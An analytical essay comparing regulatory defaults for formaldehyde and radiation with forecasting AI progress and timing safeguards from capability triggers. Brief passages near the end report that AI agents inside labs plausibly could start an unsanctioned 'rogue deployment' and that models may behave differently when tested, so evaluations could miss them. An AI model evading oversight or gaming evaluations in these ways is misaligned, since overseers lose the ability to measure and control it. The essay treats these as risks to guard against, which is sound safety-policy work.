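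In August 2024 EPA's chemical assessment programme, IRIS, kept a straight line for formaldehyde and cancer. It estimated a slope of 0.000011 per microgram per cubic metre of air from cancers among workers. EPA used IRIS values in the formal risk evaluation it completed that December, but a year later it proposed to stop using them. EPA's *Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* bases its judgement of inhaled formaldehyde on irritation of the eyes and airways, and argues that preventing irritation will also protect people from cancer. The new point of departure is 0.3 ppm with an uncertainty factor of 1, which means EPA wouldn't reduce it, according to CIRS Group's *U.S. EPA Releases Draft Update on Formaldehyde Risk Calculation, Seeks Public Comments*.

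Abandoning the linear default has much higher stakes here than it did with chloroform. On the IRIS slope, someone who breathed 0.3 ppm continuously for a lifetime would have an extra cancer risk of about 4,000 in a million. Workers exposed only during their shifts would have a lower risk, but still far above 12 in a million.

A risk evaluation decides which uses of a chemical need new rules, but doesn't set an exposure limit. Bloomberg Law's *Formaldehyde Would Be Less Risky for Some Workers Under EPA Plan* (2025) reports that EPA would no longer consider formaldehyde an unreasonable risk in certain jobs, although it still considers the chemical as a whole to be one.

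UCSF PRHE's *EPA’s proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025), from a research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, finds that the draft closely matches arguments an American Chemistry Council panel made in May 2024, and calls the result regulatory capture. OEHHA (2026) objects that the draft conflicts with the conclusions of international and US cancer agencies, and with an IRIS review that the National Academies had examined.

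The match with industry's arguments doesn't show that those arguments are wrong. EPA's own scientific advisers had also criticised its reliance on the IRIS values, but they were reviewing the March 2024 draft, so EPA already had their criticism when it completed the December 2024 evaluation. A year later, under a new administration, EPA reached a different conclusion from largely the same evidence. Protection against irritation also doesn't establish a no-effect dose for cancer. To establish one, EPA would have to show that direct DNA damage contributes nothing at low doses, which is the part of the 2005 test that is hardest to meet for formaldehyde.

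### Radiation

Radiation regulators use the same default, which they call the linear no-threshold model. The evidence comes mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Most received low doses, and the clearest increase in cancer is among the minority who received much higher ones.

A National Research Council committee endorsed the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk in 2006. The committee estimated that a dose of 100 millisieverts (mSv) would cause cancer in about one person in 100, while 42 of the 100 would get cancer from other causes. Under the model, 1 mSv, the yearly limit for members of the public, would cause one extra case in 10,000 people. A study would need nearly 400 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

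Opponents of the model instead point out that cells repair DNA and that some laboratory studies suggest low doses stimulate those defences. Supporters reply that repair isn't perfect and that radiation damages DNA directly, a mode of action that would justify keeping the straight-line model for a chemical. In 2023 a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose, with no sign that the effect per unit of dose was weaker at low doses.

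Courts and regulators have repeatedly kept the model. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit, which had earlier struck down EPA's chloroform goal, upheld the agency's limits on radioactive substances in drinking water against a challenge from the City of Waukesha and others. The same law applied in both cases, but EPA had accepted the evidence against its default only for chloroform. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, rejected three petitions to abandon the model.

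In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both the model and the rule that companies keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The order described the model as lacking a sound scientific basis and gave the commission 18 months to complete new rules. That July a report from Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, recommended keeping the limit for workers at 50 mSv a year and raising the public limit from 1 mSv to 5. If the linear model is right, a person exposed at the proposed limit would run five times the risk of someone exposed at the current one, or about one in 2,000 for each year of exposure.

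The order of events is a rough guide to whether evidence or pressure led to a departure from the default. With chloroform, the studies came first, then an expert panel, and then EPA changed its position. Manufacturers wanted that result and sued to get it, but EPA had already accepted the science. With radiation, the president announced a conclusion and then asked for a review.

### A mode of action for AI progress

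AI forecasters face similar questions about the faster progress of 2026. A mode of action for AI progress would be a chain of causes detailed enough to show whether the pace will rise, hold or fall back. As with chemicals, each link needs its own evidence, and the forecaster also has to show that the chain works outside the setting where it was measured.

METR proposes that AI is speeding up AI research. Its team spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

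Cotra checks whether each step in this chain is the right size. Capability depends on training compute and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old pace and compute growth hasn't changed, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, tripling the rate of improvement without more computing power takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are close, though people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

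nostalgebraist explains the acceleration differently, suggesting that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did and is now getting the same one-off doubling of pace that OpenAI got in 2024. Few people attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because coding agents were still weak then.

gw is concerned with OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is a different curve at a different company. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, it solved the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of ordinary human research, together with computing power it hadn't yet put to use, within a few months. gw calls this the null hypothesis, the explanation that any other has to beat.

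A further possibility is that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share would make AI responsible for about 44% of the gain, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is under half. Tadepalli also argues that AI gave Anthropic a reason to buy more research compute by making its researchers more productive, so one could still call AI the underlying cause. The distinction between labour and compute still matters for a forecast, because a company can run more copies of an AI model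 sooner than it can build a data centre.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a capability index rose by 14 points a year before the acceleration and has risen by 28 points a year since, and that a threshold is 40 points away. The table applies three of the explanations to this index. One of them, gw's, is about loss, so applying it to a capability index stretches it. The yearly doubling in the last row is invented.

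| Explanation | Pace from now on | Gain in 6 months | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed gains released together | Back to 14 points a year | 7 points | 34 months |
| Late reinforcement learning | Steady at 28 points a year | 14 points | 17 months |
| AI speeding up research | 28 points a year, doubling every year | 17 points | 12 months |

Tadepalli's explanation has no row in the table because its forecast depends on how fast Anthropic can keep adding research compute. If compute runs short, progress slows even if the models keep improving.

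METR's explanation doesn't guarantee that the pace will keep rising either. Cotra points out that ideas get harder to find, so AI has to provide ever more help to keep progress at its new speed. If that help stopped growing, the pace would gradually fall back. Progress compounds only if the help added by each generation of models more than offsets the added difficulty. A forecaster could therefore establish what EPA calls the mode of action and still not know the shape of the curve.

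For some nearby thresholds, the cause matters less than the table suggests. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Extrapolating the recent pace without further acceleration puts this in 2027. Their full model lets AI speed up its own development. When they kept only simulations in which AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the median moved to February 2027. Also requiring that this speedup was only 1.2 times in May 2026 made the predictions later.

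### Observations that would separate them

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so it offers one test of nostalgebraist's explanation. If late reinforcement learning were the whole explanation at Anthropic, the company's capability scores would have started rising faster while its pretraining loss kept falling at the old rate. METR's comparison suggests that the loss probably did fall faster in 2026. That is some evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, but the change is too unclear to rule it out.

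OpenAI's next few models will provide a test of gw's backlog explanation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham had 13 OpenAI models to work with, only a few of them from after the break. Over another six months, loss would fall by about 0.08 at the new rate, compared with 0.01 at the old one. A return to the old rate would support the backlog explanation, while a continued fast fall would count against it, unless OpenAI were still working through the backlog with larger training runs.

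Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change of pace. Adding the models that only Anthropic's staff can use makes that explanation hard to sustain, and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. The cause is still unclear, since late reinforcement learning would also produce a lasting change.

If AI assistance is the cause, other companies with similar models should be speeding up too. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, looks for this in figures OpenAI published in November. OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools had risen about tenfold since July, and each contributor was changing about eight times as many lines of code, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion. But it may only show that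 computing power limits how many experiments OpenAI can run, in which case AI could still help by choosing better ones. The gain from each experiment would be more informative than the number run.

An experiment inside a company would be the most direct test. Managers could withhold the newest models from some research teams for several months, give other teams extra computing power, and compare what each group discovers. That would distinguish Tadepalli's explanation from METR's, which the public trend lines can't do. The trial would have to be long because a new model may take a while to affect research results, as dprkay expects.

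For now, AI companies hold most of the evidence. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also unsure how to put it together. Evidence this ambiguous wouldn't justify leaving a default in chemical risk assessment, so the choice of default matters a great deal.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research already includes a question about mode of action, because it applies only if AI plausibly explains the faster progress. "Plausibly" is a low bar. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, while Anthropic says only in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it. But the burden of proof is the reverse of EPA's, because EPA keeps a chemical under the strict rule until someone establishes a safer mode of action, whereas Anthropic's threshold doesn't apply until someone makes a plausible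 case for the dangerous one.

Reversing that burden would also change what companies have reason to publish. The linear default gave chlorine manufacturers a reason to want chloroform studied closely. If regulators assumed that AI was driving the acceleration and would keep doing so, a company that expected a slower curve would have to release the data to prove it.

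## Which convention should govern which trigger

Companies and regulators may have to decide when to start building safeguards before anyone knows which curve is right. The best start date depends on the curves and on how bad it would be to start too early or too late.

### The cost of being early or late

Suppose a company's safeguards take six months to build. If it puts off starting by a month, they will be ready a month later. Let p be the probability that models cross the capability threshold within those six months. If they do, the delay means another month of dangerous models without safeguards, at a cost of C_late. If they don't, the delay saves a month of safeguards that nobody needs yet, worth C_early. The company should stop waiting when

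p × C_late > (1 − p) × C_early

or, rearranged,

p > C_early / (C_early + C_late)

This rule comes from comparing the two losses, not from any law or company policy. Shops can use the same reasoning to decide how much perishable stock to order before they know demand.

If the two costs are equal, the company should start when the chance of a crossing within six months reaches 50%. A 5% trigger implies that lateness is 19 times as costly as earliness (0.95/0.05). To use invented figures, if early safeguards cost $10 million a month in staff time and lost sales, a 5% trigger implies that a month of lateness costs $190 million. That would be right if each late month carried a 19% chance of $1 billion in damage.

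The table applies the rule to a time horizon of one calendar month. It uses an equally weighted average of the three rising curves from *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

| Cost of lateness / cost of earliness | Trigger probability | Safeguards ready by | Start building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | March 2028 | September 2027 |
| 4 | 20% | September 2027 | March 2027 |
| 9 | 10% | June 2027 | December 2026 |
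| 19 | 5% | April 2027 | October 2026 |
| 99 | 1% | January 2027 | July 2026 |

The exact ratio matters less at the cautious end. Raising it from 1 to 19 brings the start forward by eleven months, but raising it from 19 to 99 adds only three more.

Different safeguards can have different ratios. Designing a monitoring system in advance is cheap, so a company might do it on a 1% chance of needing it within the lead time. Turning away legitimate users is expensive, so the company might have to wait until the chance of needing that restriction reaches 20%. A company that treats all its safeguards as one package has to choose between preparing too late and restricting users too early.

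Both costs are hard to estimate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss the problem in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under the researchers' direction. They point out that the harm from being unprepared is vivid and easy to attribute, while the harm from excessive caution is spread out and includes innovations never pursued, which nobody can count. They also warn that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any level of precaution. In the formula, the trigger probability falls to zero as C_late grows without limit, so the company should always have started already.

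### When nobody can defend the weights

The probability p depends on the weights given to the curves. On choosing between them, the analyst who did the reanalysis says, "Your priors rule here." In a reply, Korenblit fitted a curve that the analyst had left out, a line with a break in it. The broken line received 64% of the averaging weight, but Korenblit calls this "a lean, not a clear win" because a straight line fits almost as well.

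A company that doesn't trust any weights can compare worst cases instead. Waiting turns out worst on the fastest curve that the data still allow. Starting turns out worst on the saturating curve, where models never cross and the safeguards are wasted. If p_max is the probability of crossing within the lead time on the fastest curve, the company should start when

p_max × C_late > C_early

If the company weights lateness 19 times as heavily, it starts when p_max passes 1/19, or 5.3%. This is nearly the same test as before, applied to the fastest curve alone. On the quadratic curve, the company needs safeguards ready by March or April 2027.

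The usual objection to choosing the worst case is that a curve with almost no support can set the date. Someone also has to decide which extreme curves to exclude. Defenders reply that averaging produces a precise probability from weights that are little more than guesses. That criticism is fair, but agreeing on which curves to admit takes the same kind of judgement.

A regulator could reduce the disagreement without setting exact weights. Suppose forecasters had to give at least a third of the weight to the two accelerating curves, split equally between them. The 5% date would then be June 2027 at the latest, or March if those curves got all the weight. Without this minimum, the weights considered earlier gave dates from March to November.

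### Start dates under each convention

The next table assumes a six-month lead time. Some conventions use the reanalysis, whose data end in late 2025, while others start from a 40-hour horizon in December 2026.

| Convention | Data up to | Safeguards ready by | Start building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bound on any curve | late 2025 | March 2027 | September 2026 |
| Average with equal weights, 5% date | late 2025 | April 2027 | October 2026 |
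| Bound on the best-fitting curve | late 2025 | May 2027 | November 2026 |
| Default: twice the fastest sustained rate | late 2026 | July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Average with 90% on the linear curve, 5% date | late 2025 | November 2027 | May 2027 |
| Measured trigger at 129 hours | late 2026 | December 2027 | June 2027 |
| Default: fastest sustained rate | late 2026 | March 2028 | September 2027 |
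| Linear curve's mean date, for comparison | late 2025 | September 2028 | March 2028 |

The dates for the measured trigger are only estimates of when a model will reach 129 hours. The company would start whenever a model actually reached that level.

The conventions give start dates spanning a year, but much of the spread comes from choices within each convention. Averaging gives October 2026 or May 2027, depending on the weights. The default gives January or September 2027, depending on whether the regulator adds a safety factor. The lowest bound and the equal-weight average are only a month apart, so at this threshold a company gains little by arguing over which is better in principle.

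### New models correct the forecast

Toxicologists can seldom observe the low-dose risks they estimate, but AI developers can test each new model before release and see whether the last forecast was right. In January 2026 Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a model appeared with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by November the best models had reached about 40 hours. A company that had planned around Cotra's forecast could have revised its plans in February.

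Measurements of new models correct a forecast's level much sooner than they show the curve's shape. The linear curve in the reanalysis implies a horizon of about 35 hours in December 2026, a year after its data end. A quadratic curve that starts at the same pace and reaches one month on its mean date gives about 50 hours. The measured 40 hours is compatible with both, given error bars that METR says have historically been a factor of about 2 in each direction, and wider for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

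This matters less to a company that tests often, because it has to forecast only as far as the next test plus its lead time. If the horizon doubles every D months, tests are τ months apart and safeguards take L months, the trigger has to be below the threshold by a factor of

2^((τ + L)/D)

The table uses the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and a lead time of six months.

| Time between tests | Growth to allow for | Trigger for a 730-hour threshold |
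|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.8 times | 190 hours |
| 3 months | 5.7 times | 129 hours |
| 6 months | 10 times | 72 hours |
| 12 months | 32 times | 23 hours |

If a company tests monthly instead of yearly, it can wait until its models are eight times as capable by this measure. More frequent testing is therefore a substitute for caution and probably costs little. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR catalogue of twelve company safety policies, nine of which specify how often the company must test.

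Over short periods the shape of the curve barely matters either. In the toy example from the first section, horizons grow 4.8-fold in nine months on the exponential curve and 5.4-fold on the superexponential one.

Testing before release can also make late safeguards less harmful, because a company that finds a model over the threshold can hold it back until they are ready. The company loses sales, but the public isn't exposed. If it really would hold the model back, C_late is smaller and a higher trigger probability is reasonable. But holding back a release doesn't help if the danger comes from use inside the company or from theft. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue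 deployment" running without human knowledge.

Tests may become less reliable too. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them, and expects current auditing methods to get worse. A model that behaves differently when tested could appear to be below a trigger it has already passed.

### The process can change speed

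AI can speed up the research that improves AI, whereas exposing people to a chemical doesn't change its potency. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three steps. More capable models supply more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than it seemed before METR's findings on Anthropic. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the second step.

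Davidson considers the evidence strong that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a near threshold has moved closer but still be unsure about the curve beyond it, and so about distant thresholds.

A change of speed also takes time to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 but a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the ECI, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If progress of 14 points a year suddenly doubled, a model released three months later would be 3.5 points above the old trend, which could easily be measurement error. After six months the gap would be 7 points, which is harder to dismiss. A company with a six-month lead time could therefore use it all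 up before it was sure that anything had changed.

This counts against every convention that relies on past growth, though less against a default with a safety factor.

Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the prediction that chips would keep improving at a steady rate, which became a target that manufacturers felt they had to meet. A forecast of rapid AI progress could similarly attract investment and bring the crossing date forward. If it instead prompts companies to slow down, it may later look wrong even though the alarm was justified.

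### Developers produce the data

AI developers usually run the tests, choose the measure and benefit from a later trigger date. Chemical manufacturers also gain from a lenient curve, but they have less freedom than AI developers because EPA's guidance specifies which curves assessors should fit and how to choose among them. The table shows how much time a company using the reanalysis would gain from each choice.

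| Choice | Date used | Changes to | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the quadratic curve | March 2027 | May 2027 | 2 months |
| Put 90% of the weight on the linear curve | April 2027 | November 2027 | 7 months |
| Require 80% success on a random task | March 2027 | December 2027 | 9 months |
| Leave out both accelerating curves | March 2027 | March 2028 | 12 months |

Leaving out a curve can move the lowest bound to a later date, so this convention is safe from manipulation only if someone other than the developer chooses which curves to include. The threshold also needs to be defined in advance, because a company that decided afterward that "one month" meant reliable performance rather than 50% success would gain more time than one that dropped the fastest curve.

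Technical details of the measurement matter less. METR estimates that capping task length at 8 hours would lower the best models' 50% horizons by 10–15%, or less than a month of progress at the recent pace. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that many curves for a model's chance of success fit reasonably well, and that the horizon trend stays exponential under different ones. The choice of models can still change how the trend looks. dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models using only public models, only the Opus family, or only the largest family at each date, to see how well each version matched different explanations.

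Developers have an incentive to report high scores for products they want to sell. Sarma and colleagues note that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, and cite research finding that outside testers often get lower scores than developers report. This incentive discourages developers from understating general capability. It does little to prevent understatement in tests of dangerous abilities, which a company has no reason to advertise, or in tests of models it keeps for internal use.

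Anterola and colleagues add that competition makes the problem worse. If one company adopts a weaker trigger and still claims similar safety commitments, its rivals face pressure to follow. A common minimum that outsiders can check would reduce this pressure, and companies could still choose stricter triggers.

### False alarms

Under a well-calibrated 5% rule, safeguards are ready before the crossing 19 times out of 20. With equal weights on the three rising curves, they would be ready in April 2027, eleven months before the median crossing date. Introducing safeguards that early could delay useful systems. Sarma and colleagues mention restrictions that hamper defensive uses of AI and compliance costs that large companies can bear more easily than start-ups.

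Early safeguards could also weaken compliance. Staff who have seen several triggers lead to expensive work before any danger appeared may treat the next one as a formality. This is a plausible guess, but researchers have not measured the effect at AI companies. If it is right, the harm from false alarms accumulates, and C_early should include the chance that people ignore a later alarm that matters.

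Separate triggers for preparation and restriction would help, because most early alarms would then lead only to design work and testing. That work would still be useful if models cross the threshold later than expected. The company would introduce measures that users notice only when the probability of crossing is higher.

### The case for each convention

Averaging gives a probability, which the cost rule requires. Forecasters can also check its predictions for the next six months soon after making them, though they have no similar check for a threshold several years away. Checking matters because AI forecasters have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks, with some results far out in the tails of their distributions. A date to which forecasters assign a 5% risk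 may carry a much higher one, and repeated short-term forecasts would show how much higher.

Supporters of the earliest bound can avoid most arguments about probability because they need agreement only that a curve is plausible. They accept being early so that they are rarely late. Sarma and colleagues take a similar position on security, recommending that policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines because being caught unprepared is much worse than building testing capacity too soon. Their argument is strong for testing capacity, which is useful whatever happens, but weaker for safeguards that keep people from using a model.

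A fixed default makes companies' forecasts comparable and stops companies from choosing a curve after seeing the date it predicts. Anyone can calculate twice the fastest sustained rate from a published horizon, and a company that wants a later date has a reason to share its evidence. The main weakness is that the factor of two is arbitrary. But the weights in an average are also partly arbitrary, and changes to them are harder for outsiders to notice.

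When the threshold is far away, it makes sense not to extrapolate beyond a measured margin. METR says it is unclear what a horizon of months or years means, because its tasks are self-contained while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Better curve-fitting would not fix that. A measured trigger keeps the decision near tasks that testers can set, and an outside auditor can repeat the test.

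It needs tasks that the best models fail, and these are running short. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, by a METR researcher, says that models were saturating tests such as GPQA barely a year after their release. The human completion times for long tasks are also unreliable. A statistician who works with METR says that people have completed only about 5 of its 30 longest tasks, and that the times for the rest are estimates. By one account, only about 60% of such estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured time. A company with a 129-hour trigger would therefore have to pay for long, carefully timed tasks before it could rely on the trigger.

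### A combined rule

The conventions have different weaknesses, so a regulator could use each where it works best. The following rule is a new proposal, not an existing policy:

1. An outside reviewer publishes the list of curves and a minimum weight for the accelerating ones before the next results arrive. If the curves' early bounds are no further apart than the time between tests, the company uses the averaged 5% date.
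2. If the bounds are further apart, the company stops using a date. It sets a measured trigger, with a margin for growth over the lead time and the time between tests, and compares the upper end of each model's interval with that trigger.
3. If recent measurements are missing, the company assumes twice the fastest sustained rate from the last reliable one. If it has never had a usable measurement, it treats the next model as needing safeguards until tests show otherwise.
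4. A company that wants a later date has to persuade the reviewer. Until it does, the date or trigger from the rule applies.

Starting from 40 hours in December 2026, the exponential and mildly superexponential defaults both reach a threshold of 167 hours, a working month, in about seven months. The curves agree, so averaging them works well and the choice of weights hardly matters. With a six-month lead time and any allowance for error, the company should start now.

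For the calendar-month threshold, the earliest bounds in the reanalysis are a year apart, so the second step applies. With quarterly tests, the trigger is 129 hours. If the upper end of a model's interval is twice its best estimate, the company should start when the best estimate reaches about 65 hours. At the recent pace, that would happen around February 2027, five months after the start date from the lowest bound. Given the latest measurements, that earlier date looks too cautious.

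Biological weapons fall under the third step, because Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a number. A developer would have to apply safeguards until it could rule out the need for them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

The public list of curves in the first step should be balanced. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares seven curves, four of which can bend only upwards, and includes no S-curve. That selection suits the question in its title, but an average over the same list would lean towards early dates. A reviewer setting a safeguard trigger might want that lean, but should then state it openly.

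Sarma and colleagues would object to making any of this automatic, and prefer to use indicators to structure regular assessments. They note that AI has passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable without any single one causing a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their importance once AI reaches them. But those disputes are also a reason to commit beforehand, because a company under commercial pressure can find a reason to discount a particular result. The combined rule makes the start of work automatic and leaves room for judgement in the fourth step.

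The reviewer needs access to internal models and data. METR's assessment of four companies shows that such access is possible. But if companies redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's later study, outsiders will have to trust the reviewer's decisions without seeing the reasons. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which would rule out a reviewer that a developer can hire and dismiss.

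Switching between rules also means that a small change in the bounds could move the start date by months. A company with quarterly tests would use an averaged date if the bounds were just under three months apart, but a measured trigger if they were just over. EPA's threefold cut-off has the same problem. Near the boundary, the company could calculate both start dates and use the earlier one.

A limit on pretraining loss can't replace the measured trigger in the second step, because capability also grows after pretraining. Ivanov estimates that such a limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if results from downloadable models also apply to the leading closed ones. Loss may be more useful as an early warning. Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a company could use it to decide which unfinished models to test first. Mowshowitz argues that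 how loss changes within one family of models matters most at first, and focusing on one family avoids the difficulty of comparing companies.

### Jumps between tests

The combined rule works least well when capability jumps. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made progress that would normally take half a year, or over eight months according to its title.

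Quarterly tests and a six-month lead time give the measured trigger a margin worth nine months of steady progress. Suppose a company's best model is just below the trigger, and two months later a new model is eight months of progress ahead. Only one month of the margin is left, and the safeguards will still take six months to prepare. If progress then continues at the normal pace, models will cross the threshold about five months before the safeguards are ready.

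A company could add a margin for one such jump, though two in a row would still exceed it. A jump that fits eight months of progress into two adds six months more progress than expected. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a factor of about 3.2, which lowers the trigger from 129 hours to about 41. The best models are already at about 40 hours, so a company that wanted this protection should start building its safeguards now.

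More frequent tests help only if there are intermediate models to test. A large training run can produce a much stronger model all at once, and monthly tests of the old model would give no warning. Testing unfinished models during training would catch some jumps earlier, though not those that come from a new way of using a finished model.

A longer lead time makes all of this harder, so a company whose safeguards take well over a year to prepare would do better to shorten that time by completing the slow steps in advance. If a jump in capability uses up the margin, the remaining option is to stop using the model, both inside and outside the company, until the safeguards are ready.
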